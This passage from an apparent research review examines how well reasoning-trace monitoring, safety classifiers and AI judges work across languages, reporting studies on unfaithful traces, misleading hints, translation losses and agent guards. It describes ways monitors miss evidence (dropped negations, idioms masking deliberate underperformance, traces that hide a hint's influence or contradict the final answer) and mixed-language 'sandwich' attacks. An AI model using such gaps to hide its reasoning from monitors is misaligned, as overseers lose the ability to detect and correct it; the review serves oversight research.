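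They suspect memorisation in the Qwen3 models in particular, which rarely adopted the planted number in any language. But memorisation doesn't explain the truncation results. Losing the last third of the trace cost the smaller Qwen3 model 72% to 87% of its accuracy, depending on the language, whereas a memorised answer should have survived the cut. Both results would be better explained if the model checks the last line against the steps just above it.

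### Moving traces between languages

Zhao and colleagues also gave R1-14B a question in one language together with a trace it had written for the same question in another. This helps separate the effect of the trace from that of the question's language.

The trace affected accuracy far more than the language of the question did. The model solved 38% of the Telugu problems when given its own Telugu traces and 87% when given its Chinese ones. Switching to Telugu traces lowered its accuracy on the Chinese problems from 87% to 40%. With Swahili traces, it answered between 26% and 34% of the problems correctly, whatever language they were in.

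So the model's answers depend on the trace's contents, even when the trace is in a language the model handles badly. This is weaker evidence that the individual steps matter, because a finished trace normally contains the answer, which the model could copy without following the argument.

The researchers then translated the traces into English with Google Translate and repeated the swaps. They report that translated Swahili and Telugu traces usually worked better than the originals. Their figures show this only for Swahili, where average accuracy rose from 31% to 32%, while for Telugu it fell from 39% to 35%. With 250 problems per language, neither change is large enough to mean much, so translation evidently didn't repair the traces.

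### When a model can recall the answer

How much a model relies on its trace also depends on what else it can use to answer. *The Reliance Hypothesis* (Resck, Sun et al., 2026) tested four models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions in eight languages. Half the subjects, such as medicine and world religions, mainly required knowledge, while the rest, such as algebra and formal logic, mainly required reasoning.

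In one test, a second model replaced one word of the reasoning trace with its opposite. On knowledge questions, this lowered the probability of the original answer by more than about 1% in 4% of English cases and 35% of Yoruba cases. The researchers attribute the difference to the model knowing less in Yoruba, so that it has to rely on the trace, whereas it doesn't need its reasoning when it can recall a fact in English. On reasoning questions, where there is less to recall in any language, the average effect of a mistake was no larger in languages with less text.

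The pattern also appears when the same questions are compared across the two languages. Among knowledge questions that a model answered properly in both languages, the altered word changed only the Yoruba answer 80 times and only the English answer 9 times. Among reasoning questions, the counts were 73 and 40.

The Yoruba results need some caution because the models produced a usable trace and answer for only 35% of Yoruba questions, compared with 97% of English ones, and those 35% may be unusual. In stricter checks, the gap between knowledge and reasoning questions also shrank to between a quarter and a half of its original size, and in several it was no longer statistically significant. Resck and colleagues suggest that trace monitoring may be most informative in lower-resource languages. That could be true of usable traces, but an overseer also has to deal with the 65% of Yoruba questions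 for which the models didn't produce a usable trace and answer.

These results mostly agree with those of Zhao and colleagues when models of similar size are compared. The two seem to conflict because Zhao and colleagues found more reliance on the trace outside English on maths, a reasoning task, but R1-7B showed no English exception either. Perhaps only the larger models can do grade-school maths in English without much help from the trace.

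### Answers that come before the steps

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, provide a way to check that idea. The paper comes from the same group in Munich and uses the same maths problems and three of the same models. The researchers cut each trace at every tenth of its length and asked for an answer. They were looking for latent reasoning, in which a model works out an answer internally before writing it down. At each cut, they calculated:

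latent score = accuracy × (1 − share of correct answers already written in the trace)

If a model is right on 60% of problems at some cut, and a quarter of those correct answers were already in the trace, the score at that cut is 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45. The overall score is the average over all cuts.

With no reasoning trace, R1-32B got about a fifth of the problems right on the first try in English, French and Chinese. Its overall scores were 0.53 in English, 0.51 in French, 0.45 in Chinese and 0.30 in both Swahili and Telugu. Liu and colleagues conclude that latent reasoning is much stronger in languages with a lot of training text.

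Part of the gap may reflect that the model is worse at maths in Swahili, because the latent score falls whenever a model solves fewer problems, with or without a trace. The accuracy losses that Zhao and colleagues report imply that, with the full trace, R1-32B solved roughly 45% of the Swahili problems and more than 90% of the English ones. That difference is proportionally larger than the difference in latent scores, so the scores don't show that the Swahili answers depended more on the written steps.

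The scores also don't explain why English is an exception. R1-32B was almost equally good at reaching answers early in English and French, but it adopted the planted number 12% of the time in English and 46% in French. Better error-checking in English is a plausible explanation, but neither paper tests it.

Some of the early answers came from memory. Liu and colleagues took problems that a model had solved without a trace and changed one number so that the answer would be different. Without a trace, the models still gave the old answer for about 30% of these problems in most languages. (In about a tenth of the edited problems, the old answer was in fact still right.)

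Latent reasoning almost disappeared on AIME problems, where R1-32B scored 0.06 in English and 0.00 in Swahili. The model rarely got these problems right before the answer appeared in the trace, which supports the argument that hard problems force a model to use its written reasoning, whatever the language. But what counts as hard depends on the model, and AISI's results for GPT-6 Astra suggest that newer models can do far more without writing anything.

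A long trace may also contain a lot of text that has no effect on the answer. Nemotron-32B, a model trained with reinforcement learning, often wrote the correct answer within the first fifth of its steps and then kept reflecting. A monitor can't assume that the later reflections influenced the answer.

### Whether the steps hold together

Another approach is to check whether the steps in a trace form a derivation. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *Beyond Input Understanding* for Qwen3 models in 12 languages. They kept each maths problem in English and changed only the language of the reasoning, so a model couldn't fail by misreading a translated question.

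For every problem, the researchers collected five English solutions from a stronger model and had GPT-5.4 convert each into a graph. Each point in a graph is a fact the solver has to establish, such as an equation or an intermediate result, and the arrows show which facts depend on which. GPT-5.4 then compared each trace with the graphs. These are the results for Qwen3-4B on problems of medium difficulty.

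| Language of reasoning | Required facts established | Dependencies preserved | Harmful steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 78% | 68% | 4% |
| French | 74% | 61% | 7% |
| Telugu | 19% | 6% | 47% |
| Swahili | 12% | 4% | 69% |

A harmful step is one that contains bad arithmetic, contradicts an established fact or uses the wrong quantity. In one Swahili trace, the model correctly calculates a quarter of 1,000 as 250. It should then take a third of the remaining 750, but it never works out the remainder and instead takes a third of 250. A good translation would let an English-speaking reviewer find this mistake in seconds.

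Across all languages other than English, traces with correct final answers established an average of 91% of the required facts, compared with 36% for traces with wrong answers. Among the hardest problems, the figures were 79% and 26%. We would expect this gap if the steps produce the answer, but it could also appear if models write better derivations for problems they can solve internally.

An intervention gives somewhat better evidence. When the researchers detected that Qwen3-4B had begun to repeat itself, they discarded the continuation and let it try again. Accuracy rose from 4.8% to 35.2% in Swahili, but only from 8.0% to 8.8% in Telugu. Retrying every problem, whether or not the model had repeated itself, raised Swahili accuracy to only 14.4%, so extra attempts alone don't explain the gain. At least in Swahili, the model was getting some problems wrong because its written reasoning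 broke down.

Traces also differ between languages when the answers are right. Sun, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Reasons*, compared correct responses from six larger models, including Claude Opus 4.6, in seven languages. They matched the steps of each pair of traces by meaning. As a control, two of the models answered about 100 questions per benchmark twice in English, with the question reworded the second time. For 272 of the 337 questions that could be compared, the two English traces resembled each other more than the English trace resembled its counterparts in other languages.

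Sun and colleagues make no claim about faithfulness, and two different traces can both be sound. Liu and colleagues found that, in their models, evidence for the correct answer built up through the layers similarly in every language, so different written steps don't necessarily mean different internal computations. But an English trace may contain evidence that a monitor would not find in the Arabic trace for the same question, even with a perfect translation.

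### Misleading hints in thirteen languages

In *The Fragility of Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Across Typologically Diverse Languages*, Onyame, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran a hint test on 16 models in 13 languages. They report that reasoning traces were unfaithful 95.9% of the time on average, and that models often commit to the hinted answer within the first 15% of generation.

They used two hints, both meant to lead the model from the correct option, A, to a wrong one, C. The simple hint points directly to C. The complex hint tells the model to number the options A = 0, B = 1, C = 2 and D = 3, and gives the correct answer as the letter for (K + Q) mod 4, the remainder when K + Q is divided by 4.

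In an example on the project page, Qwen3-32B has to rank five chemicals by how readily they react. It works through the chemistry, arrives at the ranking in option A and explains why option C is wrong. It then turns to the hint and notes that it must choose values for K and Q because the prompt doesn't define them. It sets K to 1, for the number of correct options, and Q to 1, for the number of questions it has answered correctly so far. The sum is 2, so it answers C.

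Onyame and colleagues regard this as deceptive because the model made up definitions that produce the hinted answer. They attribute 67% of failures to such invented procedures. But a reader of the trace can see that the chemistry pointed to A, that the model changed its answer because of the formula, and that it invented the values, so a competent monitor should flag it.

It is also unclear whether the model was aiming for C, which the complex hint never names. If you continue the numbering down the alphabet, K is 10 and Q is 16, and the formula gives C. Qwen3-32B may have worked this out without writing it down and then looked for a justification. Or the two undefined variables may have confused it, and it picked the simplest values. A model that chose its values at random would get C about a quarter of the time.

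The study's breakdown of wrong answers suggests that confusion was common. Under the complex hint, many answers moved to B or D instead of C. In low-resource languages, answers generally moved to C less often and to B or D more often. The researchers describe this as broader instability in the models' reasoning.

In another example, which is harder to dismiss, GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning trace calculates the right value for an astrophysics question, labels the hint a "nonsense hidden instruction" and selects A. Its final output gives the same value but marks C. A monitor that read only the trace would miss this, but comparing the trace with the output would reveal the mismatched letters in almost any language.

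### What the 95.9% measures

The rate covers only responses that chose the hinted answer. Suppose a hint changes 40 out of 100 answers in English, and the traces conceal its influence in 36 of them. In another language, it changes 5 out of 100, and the traces conceal its influence in all 5. The rates are 90% and 100%, but the traces would mislead the overseer 36 times in English and 5 times in the other language. Counting concealed hints per 100 questions would be more useful for comparing languages.

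The rate could also include ordinary mistakes. In a third example, GPT-4o-mini finds fault with every option, picks C as the most reasonable and only then discusses the hint. Onyame and colleagues think the hint had already determined the choice, but the model may equally have found the chemistry too difficult and guessed. Telling these apart requires knowing how the model answers the same question without a hint.

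A rate this high also cannot show that oversight is worse outside English. The researchers say that failures are strongest in low-resource languages, but most combinations of model and language had rates close to the maximum. If the English rate is 95%, the rate in another language can be at most five percentage points higher.

Earlier results suggest that models working in English very often leave out the hint in this kind of test. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, gave three small models English questions with hints such as a Stanford professor's supposed opinion. For every model, dataset and type of hint, at least 80% of the responses that switched to the hinted answer didn't mention the hint. For two of the three types, almost none mentioned it. The models and questions were different, so these figures aren't directly comparable with the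 95.9%, but they show that leaving out hints isn't specific to Swahili.

The type of hint can also matter a lot. *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, a 2026 paper on open-weight reasoning models, found that models' thinking and answers diverged at rates from 38.7% to 72.2%, depending on the hint. A comparison of languages would be more informative with a hint that produces mid-range rates.

Zaman and Srivastava also dispute that leaving out a hint makes a trace unfaithful. They took traces that had failed the hint test and replaced them with three dots. In many settings this changed more than 20% of the answers, so those traces had mattered even though they didn't mention the hint. Onyame's results are compatible with Zhao's because the steps in a trace can likewise drive the answer while the trace omits what prompted them. But the omission is still a serious problem for an overseer trying to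 find out why a model gave a bad answer, whether or not one calls it unfaithful.

The claim about early commitment comes from tracking the probabilities of the four answer letters while a model writes. The published curves for GPT-OSS-120B show C leading almost immediately in responses that followed the simple hint. This isn't very surprising, because the prompt has just given C as the answer. An early lead is commitment only if later reasoning can't overturn it, and the same curves show A and C still competing in responses that ended with A. Under the complex hint, A could lead for a while before C overtook it, as seems to have happened in the Qwen3-32B example.

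Researchers could check this with a truncation test. They would keep the first 15% of a trace, replace the rest with sound reasoning that leads to A, and see whether the model still answers C. If it did so more often in Yoruba than in English, that would be evidence that written reasoning in Yoruba is a worse guide to what drives the answer.

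## Measurements of translation and of monitors that work in many languages

Even if a trace reflects what led a model to its answer, it only helps a monitor that can understand it. When a trace is in another language, the monitor can read a machine translation, usually into English (translated monitoring), or read the original (direct monitoring). Most measurements of either approach come from research on safety classifiers, which label a prompt or an answer as safe or unsafe, and on AI judges, which grade other models' answers.

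### The steps of translated monitoring

Software splits the text before translation, since a trace can run to many pages and many translation models work best on sentences or paragraphs. This can separate a sentence from the context it needs. For example, the Japanese 削除してから報告する means "delete, then report", with no subject or object. A translator without the previous sentence has to guess them, and the guess may determine whether the monitor reads the sentence as the model's plan or as a description of what a program does.

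The next step is to identify the language of each piece. *X-Guard* (Upadhayay and Behzadan, 2025) describes a pipeline that detects the language, translates the text into English and then classifies it as safe or unsafe. Text that the detector labels as English skips the translator. If a pipeline like this gives each paragraph one label, a German sentence in an English paragraph will reach the monitor untranslated. This does little harm if the monitor can process German, but otherwise the monitor may miss harmful content in that sentence. Very short pieces are hard to label, and a phrase like "相似 triangles" has no single correct label because it mixes Chinese and English.

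Translation can change the evidence a monitor sees. If the translator drops a negation, "I should not skip the test" becomes "I should skip the test". If it drops a hedge, "I could perhaps skip it" becomes "I will skip it". Idioms can cause both misses and false alarms. The Chinese 摸鱼, literally "touching fish", means slacking off at work. A monitor for deliberate underperformance should notice this, but a word-for-word translation hides it. 走后门, literally "going through the back door", means getting something through personal connections, but a literal translation could set off an alert about a backdoor in code.

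Machine translators also add text that has no basis in the original. Upadhayay and Behzadan report their translator's edit rate, the number of word edits needed to turn its output into a reference translation, as a percentage of the reference's length. It averaged 373% for the languages the translator originally covered and 343% for the ones they added. A rate above 100% is possible only if the output is longer than the reference, so some outputs must have contained a great deal of added text.

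A fluent translator can tidy up a reasoning trace. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* reports that asking a translator to render a chain of thought "returns a tidy summary", so the researchers had a model solve each problem afresh in Greek. A summary may leave out the hesitations and abandoned plans that a monitor is meant to detect. It may also turn a nonsensical passage into a plausible sentence, which removes the sign that something was wrong.

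The pipeline should therefore check the translation before relying on it. A common method is back-translation, in which software translates the English back into the original language and compares the result with the original. *MrGuard* (2025), which describes another multilingual safety classifier, does this with a small model that scores how similar two sentences are in meaning. Such scores may barely change when a single "not" disappears. Back-translation can also hide a mistake by reversing it. If the translator renders 摸鱼 as "touching fish", it may well turn "touching fish" back into 摸鱼, and the check will find a perfect match.

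Human checks are better but need people who know the language. In *PolyGuard*, Kumar, Jain and colleagues (2025) had three people rate each translation, using 50 translations per language in 16 languages. The average quality was 81 out of 100. The raters also labelled the English originals and the translations as harmful or safe, and the majority label for a translation almost always matched the one for its original (an agreement score of 0.94 out of 1). Individual raters agreed with each other much less (0.46), so even people who can read a text often disagree about whether it is harmful.

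Finally, the pipeline sends flagged cases to a person. A reviewer who reads only English sees the same translation as the monitor, so a mistake that misled the monitor will probably mislead the reviewer too. The reviewer also needs the original text and access to someone who can read it. *What Makes Good Multilingual Reasoning?* (2026) shows what such a review might look like. Participants received French traces divided into steps and were asked to check the labels on each step, with "not sure" as a permitted answer.

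### An illustrative calculation

This example uses invented numbers to show how small losses add up. Suppose 1,000 traces each contain one sentence that reveals misbehaviour, all in a language other than English.

| Step | Success rate | Traces still on course for detection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Identify the language | 98% | 980 |
| Keep the telling detail in translation | 90% | 882 |
| Monitor notices it | 85% | about 750 |

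The pipeline catches about 75% of the cases (0.98 × 0.90 × 0.85), although no step fails more than 15% of the time. A monitor that reads the original traces is better if it catches more than 75% of the cases. A strong monitor may well do so on Chinese or Spanish traces, because it loses little compared with reading English. A small monitor trained mostly on English might catch only 50% of the cases in Swahili traces, and translation would then be better.

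But the translator is likely to be worse in Swahili too. If it keeps the telling detail only 60% of the time, the pipeline also catches just 50%, so translating gains nothing. Translation helps most when the translator handles the language much better than the monitor does. This is more likely with a small, cheap monitor than with a frontier model, which may be as good at the language as any translator.

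The calculation assumes that the steps fail independently and that a failure at any step means the case is missed. Real pipelines can do better when, for example, a trace states its plan twice. If the translator loses each mention independently, at least one survives 99% of the time, and the overall rate rises to 82%. Pipelines can also do worse, because a passage that mixes languages may be hard both to identify and to translate.

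A developer can also run both methods and raise an alert if either flags a trace. If the direct monitor catches 70% of the cases and its misses are unrelated to the pipeline's, the two together catch 92.5%. They will probably catch fewer, because a vague remark is hard to recognise in any language. Using both could also produce up to 2,000 false alerts per 100,000 harmless traces, instead of 1,000, if each method wrongly flags 1% of them.

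### A translation pipeline against a direct reader

*X-Guard* comes close to testing this choice. Its 3-billion-parameter classifier was 97.2% accurate on 500 English responses. When Upadhayay and Behzadan translated these responses into 132 languages with Google's translation service and ran them through the whole pipeline, accuracy fell to 70.4%.

They traced low scores in several languages to particular translation failures. They used mBART-50, a 2020 model that originally translated about 50 languages into English, and trained it further to cover 132. The model averaged 39.7 for the languages it originally covered and 19.1 for the rest on BLEU, a 0-to-100 measure of how many word sequences a translation shares with a reference translation.

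For seven languages, they compared the pipeline with Llama Guard 3, an 8-billion-parameter classifier from Meta that read the same texts without translation. The last two columns show how many points of accuracy each system lost compared with its own English result.

| Language | X-Guard, translating first | Llama Guard 3, reading directly | X-Guard's loss | Llama Guard's loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
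| English | 97.2% (no translation) | 92.4% | – | – |
| German | 82.8% | 79.0% | 14.4 | 13.4 |
| French | 70.4% | 87.2% | 26.8 | 5.2 |
| Hindi | 85.0% | 72.8% | 12.2 | 19.6 |
| Italian | 73.1% | 80.4% | 24.1 | 12.0 |
| Portuguese | 81.6% | 80.2% | 15.6 | 12.2 |
| Spanish | 70.8% | 80.6% | 26.4 | 11.8 |
| Thai | 81.0% | 75.0% | 16.2 | 17.4 |

X-Guard was more accurate in four of the seven languages. But it started almost five points ahead in English, perhaps because it trained on labels from the same panel of AI judges that labelled the test, so it is fairer to compare how much accuracy each method lost relative to English. Translating first lost less than reading directly in Hindi and Thai, but more in all five European languages. This fits the calculation above, since translation helped where the direct reader was weakest.

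The French and Spanish results probably reflect the translator used, mBART-50. Few languages are easier to translate into English, and current models would do much better. The test also favours the pipeline because the texts were originally in English. Translating a machine translation back into English is likely to be easier than translating what a native speaker, or a model reasoning in that language, would write. Upadhayay and Behzadan acknowledge that their system has trouble with slang and culture-specific harmful content.

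X-Guard was also tested on 100 mixed-language prompts in the style of a "sandwich attack", which hides a harmful question between two harmless ones in different languages. X-Guard recognises this format and translates the questions one by one. It classified 83% of the prompts correctly, compared with 62% for Llama Guard 3, which doesn't officially support any of the five languages (Nepali, Persian, Maithili, Arabic and Vietnamese). Splitting the text by language helped here, but these prompts had easily found boundaries, which are missing from Chinese reasoning with an English word in every third sentence.

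### Classifiers trained in many languages

Developers can instead translate the training data once and let the classifier read each text untranslated. Kumar and colleagues trained PolyGuard on 1.91 million examples in 17 languages, mostly machine translations of English data, plus some real conversations. They compared it with other classifiers on three versions of the Aegis safety test set: the original English, a full translation, and one that mixes languages. The scores are F1, which combines the share of harmful texts a classifier catches with the share of its alerts that are correct.

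| Classifier | English | Translated | Mixed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PolyGuard (Qwen2.5 version) | 87.9 | 83.0 | 85.1 |
| Aegis-Defensive | 83.9 | 75.2 | 80.4 |
| MD Judge | 83.0 | 42.5 | 74.1 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 67.4 | 62.2 | 66.9 |

MD Judge, which was trained mainly on English, lost almost half its score on the translated text. *MrGuard* reports that two classifiers trained on English did well in English and much worse in other languages. All four classifiers in the table did better on mixed text than on fully translated text, presumably because some of the English remained. Even so, MD Judge fell from 91.2 to 50.0 on another set of prompts, written to attack models by mixing languages, while PolyGuard fell only from 94.1 to 88.6.

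Kumar and colleagues' results give a rough upper limit on how well English classifiers would do on machine translations into English, which they didn't test. The translated tests were originally in English, so a perfect translation back would restore the original text, and the classifier would get its English score. On Aegis, MD Judge would then score 83.0, the same as PolyGuard scores without translation, so any translation errors would put MD Judge behind. On MultiJail, a set of harmful requests in several languages, MD Judge could reach 91.2, compared with PolyGuard's 86.4, so translating first would be better if translation errors lowered MD Judge's score by less than about five points.

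By the same reasoning, PolyGuard itself could gain at most about 5 points from reading translations on Aegis and 7.5 on MultiJail, but up to 37 on a third set, XSafety, where its score fell from 72.1 in English to 35.3 in other languages. Training in many languages therefore doesn't always make translation unnecessary. None of PolyGuard's 17 languages has as little available text as Yoruba or Amharic. *CREST* (2025) aims to cover more languages while training on fewer. It groups 100 languages by similarity and trains a classifier on 13 of them, in the hope that what it learns will carry over to the rest of each group.

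### How consistently AI judges grade across languages

A safety classifier mostly needs to recognise harmful subject matter. A monitor also has to judge whether a line of reasoning is sound or honest, which is closer to the work of an AI judge. Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, gave five judges the same questions and answers in up to 20 languages per task, and 25 overall. They measured consistency with Fleiss' kappa, which adjusts for agreement by chance:

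kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A score of 1 means the judge gives the same verdict in every language, and 0 means its verdicts match no more often than chance. The average was about 0.3. Agreement with the English verdicts was usually higher for European languages and lower for languages with less text. On grade-school maths, Llama-3.3-70B's verdicts in Telugu agreed with its English verdicts barely more often than chance (0.002).

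These kappa scores make the judges look more inconsistent than they were, because every answer in the test was correct. A judge that accepts nearly everything will agree with itself very often by chance, so it has little room to score above chance. The multilingual model Aya accepted 96.9% of the answers in a reading test and had a kappa of 0.30. By the kappa formula, its verdicts on the same answer in two languages agreed about 96% of the time. GPT-4o's results on maths are more worrying, because it accepted 85% of the answers with a kappa of 0.24, which works out at about 80% agreement.

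For a monitor, rejecting a correct answer is like raising a false alarm. The test contained no wrong answers, so it doesn't measure how many a judge would miss in each language. Fu and Liu say that wrong answers with exact equivalents in many languages are hard to obtain.

Neither larger models nor multilingual training reliably made the judges more consistent, but asking a judge to explain its verdict helped. Fu and Liu also recommend taking a majority vote among three open-weight models. Across the five tasks with yes-or-no verdicts, the vote was more consistent than the worst of the three models in four tasks, but more consistent than the best in only two.

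All five judges are now old. *Does the Judge Prefer English?* (Yin, 2026) tested four newer ones on 419 pairs of responses where the better response was known. GPT-4.1 Mini, instructed to preserve every mistake, translated each pair into Chinese and also rewrote it in a natural mixture of Chinese and English. The last two columns show how often a judge's choice differed from its choice in English.

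| Judge | Correct in English | Correct in Chinese | Correct in mixed text | Changed in Chinese | Changed in mixed text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 89.5% | 86.5% | 86.5% | 11.1% | 10.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87.5% | 83.3% | 82.3% | 11.1% | 12.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.5% | 74.0% | 73.9% | 14.2% | 12.3% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 77.9% | 71.7% | 72.0% | 14.4% | 12.9% |

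Every judge was most accurate in English, but the losses in other languages were only three to six points. The judges changed more choices than these losses suggest because some changes corrected mistakes. Going by Yin's figures, GPT-4.1 Mini must have switched from right to wrong on about 10% of comparisons in Chinese and from wrong to right on about 4%. Many of the changes may also have come in close cases where the judge was unsure. Claude Haiku changed its choice on 13.6% of the English pairs when Yin only swapped the order of the two responses.

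These judges did about as well on mixed text as on plain Chinese, so for this pair of languages, translating before judging would help only if the translation lost less than those few points. The result may not hold for mixed Amharic and English, which is much rarer in training data.

### Judging translations instead of originals

Samway, Takagi and colleagues (2026) made one of the few direct comparisons of grading with and without translation in *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* They asked models in eight languages whether a government should restrict various rights, translated the non-English answers into English, and had GPT-4.1 grade them from 1 (strongly reject) to 5 (strongly endorse). They also had original answers graded without translation. The two sets of scores were close for languages with a large or moderate amount of text, but the scores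 based on English were more extreme. This could happen if translation removed hedges, since "acceptable under certain conditions" belongs nearer the middle of the scale than "acceptable". However, the judge may just use the ends of the scale more when it reads English.

Two people also graded 100 of the answers. They gave the same score 56% of the time and were within one point of each other 95% of the time. Only four of GPT-4.1's scores differed from either person's by two points or more. Samway and colleagues first tried Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, but it refused to grade more than half of the answers. A monitoring pipeline could have the same problem, since it has to process material that models learn to avoid.

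*Checklist Engineering Empowers Multilingual LLM Judges* (2025) describes a judge that translates the question and the response into English and uses the translations to write a checklist before deciding. On a test of reasoning in 11 languages, it was right 77% of the time on average, compared with 64% for Qwen2.5-7B, an ordinary chat model. Translation probably explains little of that gap, because it was 10 points in English, where there is nothing to translate, and about 13 points in the other languages.

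Few researchers who use AI judges in several languages check them against people in each language. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) surveys 33 papers that use AI judges in this way, and finds that most rely on a single judge model and that researchers tend to trust the verdicts too much. The survey cites more than 80% agreement between GPT-4 and people, but that figure is for English. AI judges may be too generous in other languages. Fu and Liu cite earlier work in which AI judges gave higher scores than people did, and an equally lenient monitor would miss more misbehaviour.

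### Monitors that read a request in one language and actions in another

A monitor of agents often receives text in several languages at once. Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, tested 19 monitors that decide whether to block an agent's next action. They translated only the user's request and left the agent's reasoning, its earlier actions and the results of those actions unchanged, so any change in a verdict must come from the translation or from the monitor's own randomness. To measure that randomness, they also ran each monitor on requests with only the spacing changed. The table gives the percentage of 1,220 proposed actions on which the verdict changed. It omits Gemini 3.8 Flash because its rate was 0.0 in every language.

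| Monitor | Spacing only | German | Turkish | Swahili | Amharic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.7 | 2.3 | 2.8 | – | – |
| Nemotron 3.5 30B | 4.2 | 6.0 | 6.6 | 6.4 | 8.3 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | 3.8 | 5.2 | 7.9 | 10.8 | 11.1 |
| TS-Guard 7.6B | 4.5 | 7.2 | 9.3 | 8.6 | 8.6 |
| ShieldAgent 7B | 1.6 | 8.0 | 8.4 | 12.1 | 11.9 |

The language of the request barely affected the frontier models. It affected small models more, especially in languages with less text, and it had the largest effect on models built specifically to monitor agents, such as TS-Guard and ShieldAgent. Rewording the requests in English had less effect than translating them, so a change of wording does not fully explain the effect of translation.

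The kind of mistake tended to depend on the model's size. Open models with 12 to 30 billion parameters blocked more harmless actions than they did in English, by up to 5 percentage points. Missed attacks increased significantly only in some models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Nemotron Nano 9B caught 54% of unsafe actions when the request was in English and about 47% when it was in Amharic. ShieldAgent mostly did better in other languages, because it blocked 44% of harmless actions in English and fewer in every other language.

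Translation affects some requests much more than the average. When a request to recommend a highly rated hotel in Paris was translated into Turkish, the share of steps that TS-Guard blocked rose from 12% to 92%. Demirkiran and Ernstberger suspect that some monitors react to the mismatch between the translated request and the agent's reasoning, which often restates the request in English. Translating the request back into English for the monitor might fix that, but they didn't test it.

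Gemini's verdicts were perfectly stable, evidently because it was judging from the English record of the agent's actions. Its verdicts didn't change even when Demirkiran and Ernstberger removed the user's request altogether. If a Turkish company used the agent, the files, web pages and perhaps the agent's reasoning would be in Turkish too, so the monitor would have no English record to rely on. In the Swahili and Amharic results, translation errors may account for some of the effect, because nobody on the team reads either language and the researchers relied on back-translation and two AI judges to check the translations.

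### Why the results may not carry over to reasoning traces

A search found no studies that give a monitor the same reasoning traces both in translation and in the original, though one may exist. In the closest experiment, Zhao and colleagues translated Swahili and Telugu traces into English and had a model answer from them. They report that the model usually did better with the translations than with the originals, although the average differences were too small to mean much. A translation can also preserve the answer to a maths problem but lose a remark about cheating.

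One difference between a trace and the material in the studies above is that the only evidence in a trace may be one hedged sentence among pages of ordinary work. A request for help with a bomb is usually about bombs throughout, and a classifier will recognise it even if the translation gets a fifth of the words wrong. The high agreement on labels in *PolyGuard* is therefore little evidence that translation would preserve the one relevant sentence in a trace.

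Traces also contain a lot of code, formulas and names that a translator should leave unchanged. If a model writes in a German trace that it will overwrite the variable "summe", and the translator changes the name to "sum", a monitor searching the code for "sum" may not find it. Wang and colleagues found that traces mix languages more than finished answers do, so a judge tested on answers will have handled little mixed-language text.

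Finished answers can also look alike when the reasoning behind them differs. Sun and colleagues compared correct responses to a multilingual exam across languages and found a similarity of about 0.79 for whole texts, but only 0.51 to 0.57 for individual steps. *Beg to Differ* (2025) used an automated method, validated by people, to check whether traces logically supported their answers. Accuracy was 80% in languages with a lot of text and 70% in those with little, while the drop in support was more than twice as large. Testing a monitor only on answers would have exposed it to much less of this variation.

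A model that reasons in English about a question in another language can misinterpret the question, and *The Reasoning Lingua Franca* (2025) finds that such mistakes can lead to wrong answers. Every later step in the trace may be sound and legible, so a monitor has to compare the trace with the original question to catch the error. The monitor therefore needs to handle the user's language even though the reasoning is in English.

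Some evidence suggests that long reasoning can be translated usefully. *Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Across Languages* found that models learned better from English traces machine-translated into other languages than from traces that models wrote in those languages. The translations evidently preserved enough of the method for another model to learn from it. But they were translations from English, and they only had to preserve how to solve a problem. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) proposes training a model specifically to rewrite hard-to-read traces for monitors, which would require it to preserve the evidence that monitors need.

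## Field evidence: content moderation and joint government tests

Laboratory tests measure how well a classifier or an AI judge handles each language, but not how an organisation copes with running such a system every day. Social media companies have years of experience moderating posts in more languages than most of their staff can read. They use classifiers to find suspicious posts and human reviewers to decide the harder cases. Governments have also begun to compare AI judges with people who speak the relevant languages.

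### How far the comparison with social media goes

Social media companies and AI developers both have too much text for people to read, so software chooses most of what reviewers see. Companies also learn how well their classifiers work largely from reviewers' decisions, so they know least about how the classifiers perform in the languages with the fewest reviewers.

But a social network's users are many people with their own aims, who write in whatever language they like and may change their wording to avoid removal. Facebook can't ask Arabic speakers to post in English. A model's traces come from a system that the developer trains, so the developer can ask it to reason in English, usually with little loss of accuracy, and can run it again on the same task.

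In other ways the developer's position is harder. Nobody is a native speaker of the odd vocabulary that some models drift into, so a developer can't hire one the way a platform can hire someone who reads Estonian. Every copy of a model has the same habits, so a phrase that the monitor misreads may turn up in many runs. Monitoring mistakes are also less likely to come to light, because few people outside the developer see raw traces, while platform users see each other's posts, report them and appeal against wrong decisions. Finally, training a model on a monitor's verdicts can teach it to hide its intentions, whereas deleting a post doesn't retrain its author.

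The moderation record is therefore better evidence about organisations than about models. It shows where companies put their staff, what they measure and how long they take to fix a known fault.

### Arabic and Hebrew at Meta in May 2021

In May 2021, protests over the eviction of Palestinian families in East Jerusalem grew into wider violence, with Hamas firing rockets at Israel and Israel bombing Gaza. Civil society groups complained that Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, was restricting Palestinian speech and leaving up posts that were antisemitic or contributed to the violence. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, called for an independent examination of how Meta moderated content in Arabic and Hebrew.

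In September 2022, the consultancy BSR (Business for Social Responsibility) published *Human Rights Due Diligence of Meta's Impacts in Israel and Palestine in May 2021*, which Meta had commissioned. BSR interviewed Meta's staff and people affected by the company's moderation decisions, and examined internal data and individual cases.

Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew, so its systems detected possible violations in Arabic at a much higher rate before anybody reported them. BSR also attributes the difference to Meta's rules on terrorist organisations, which partly reflect US law. Hamas is on the US list and also governs Gaza, so ordinary political posts by Palestinians were more likely to break those rules.

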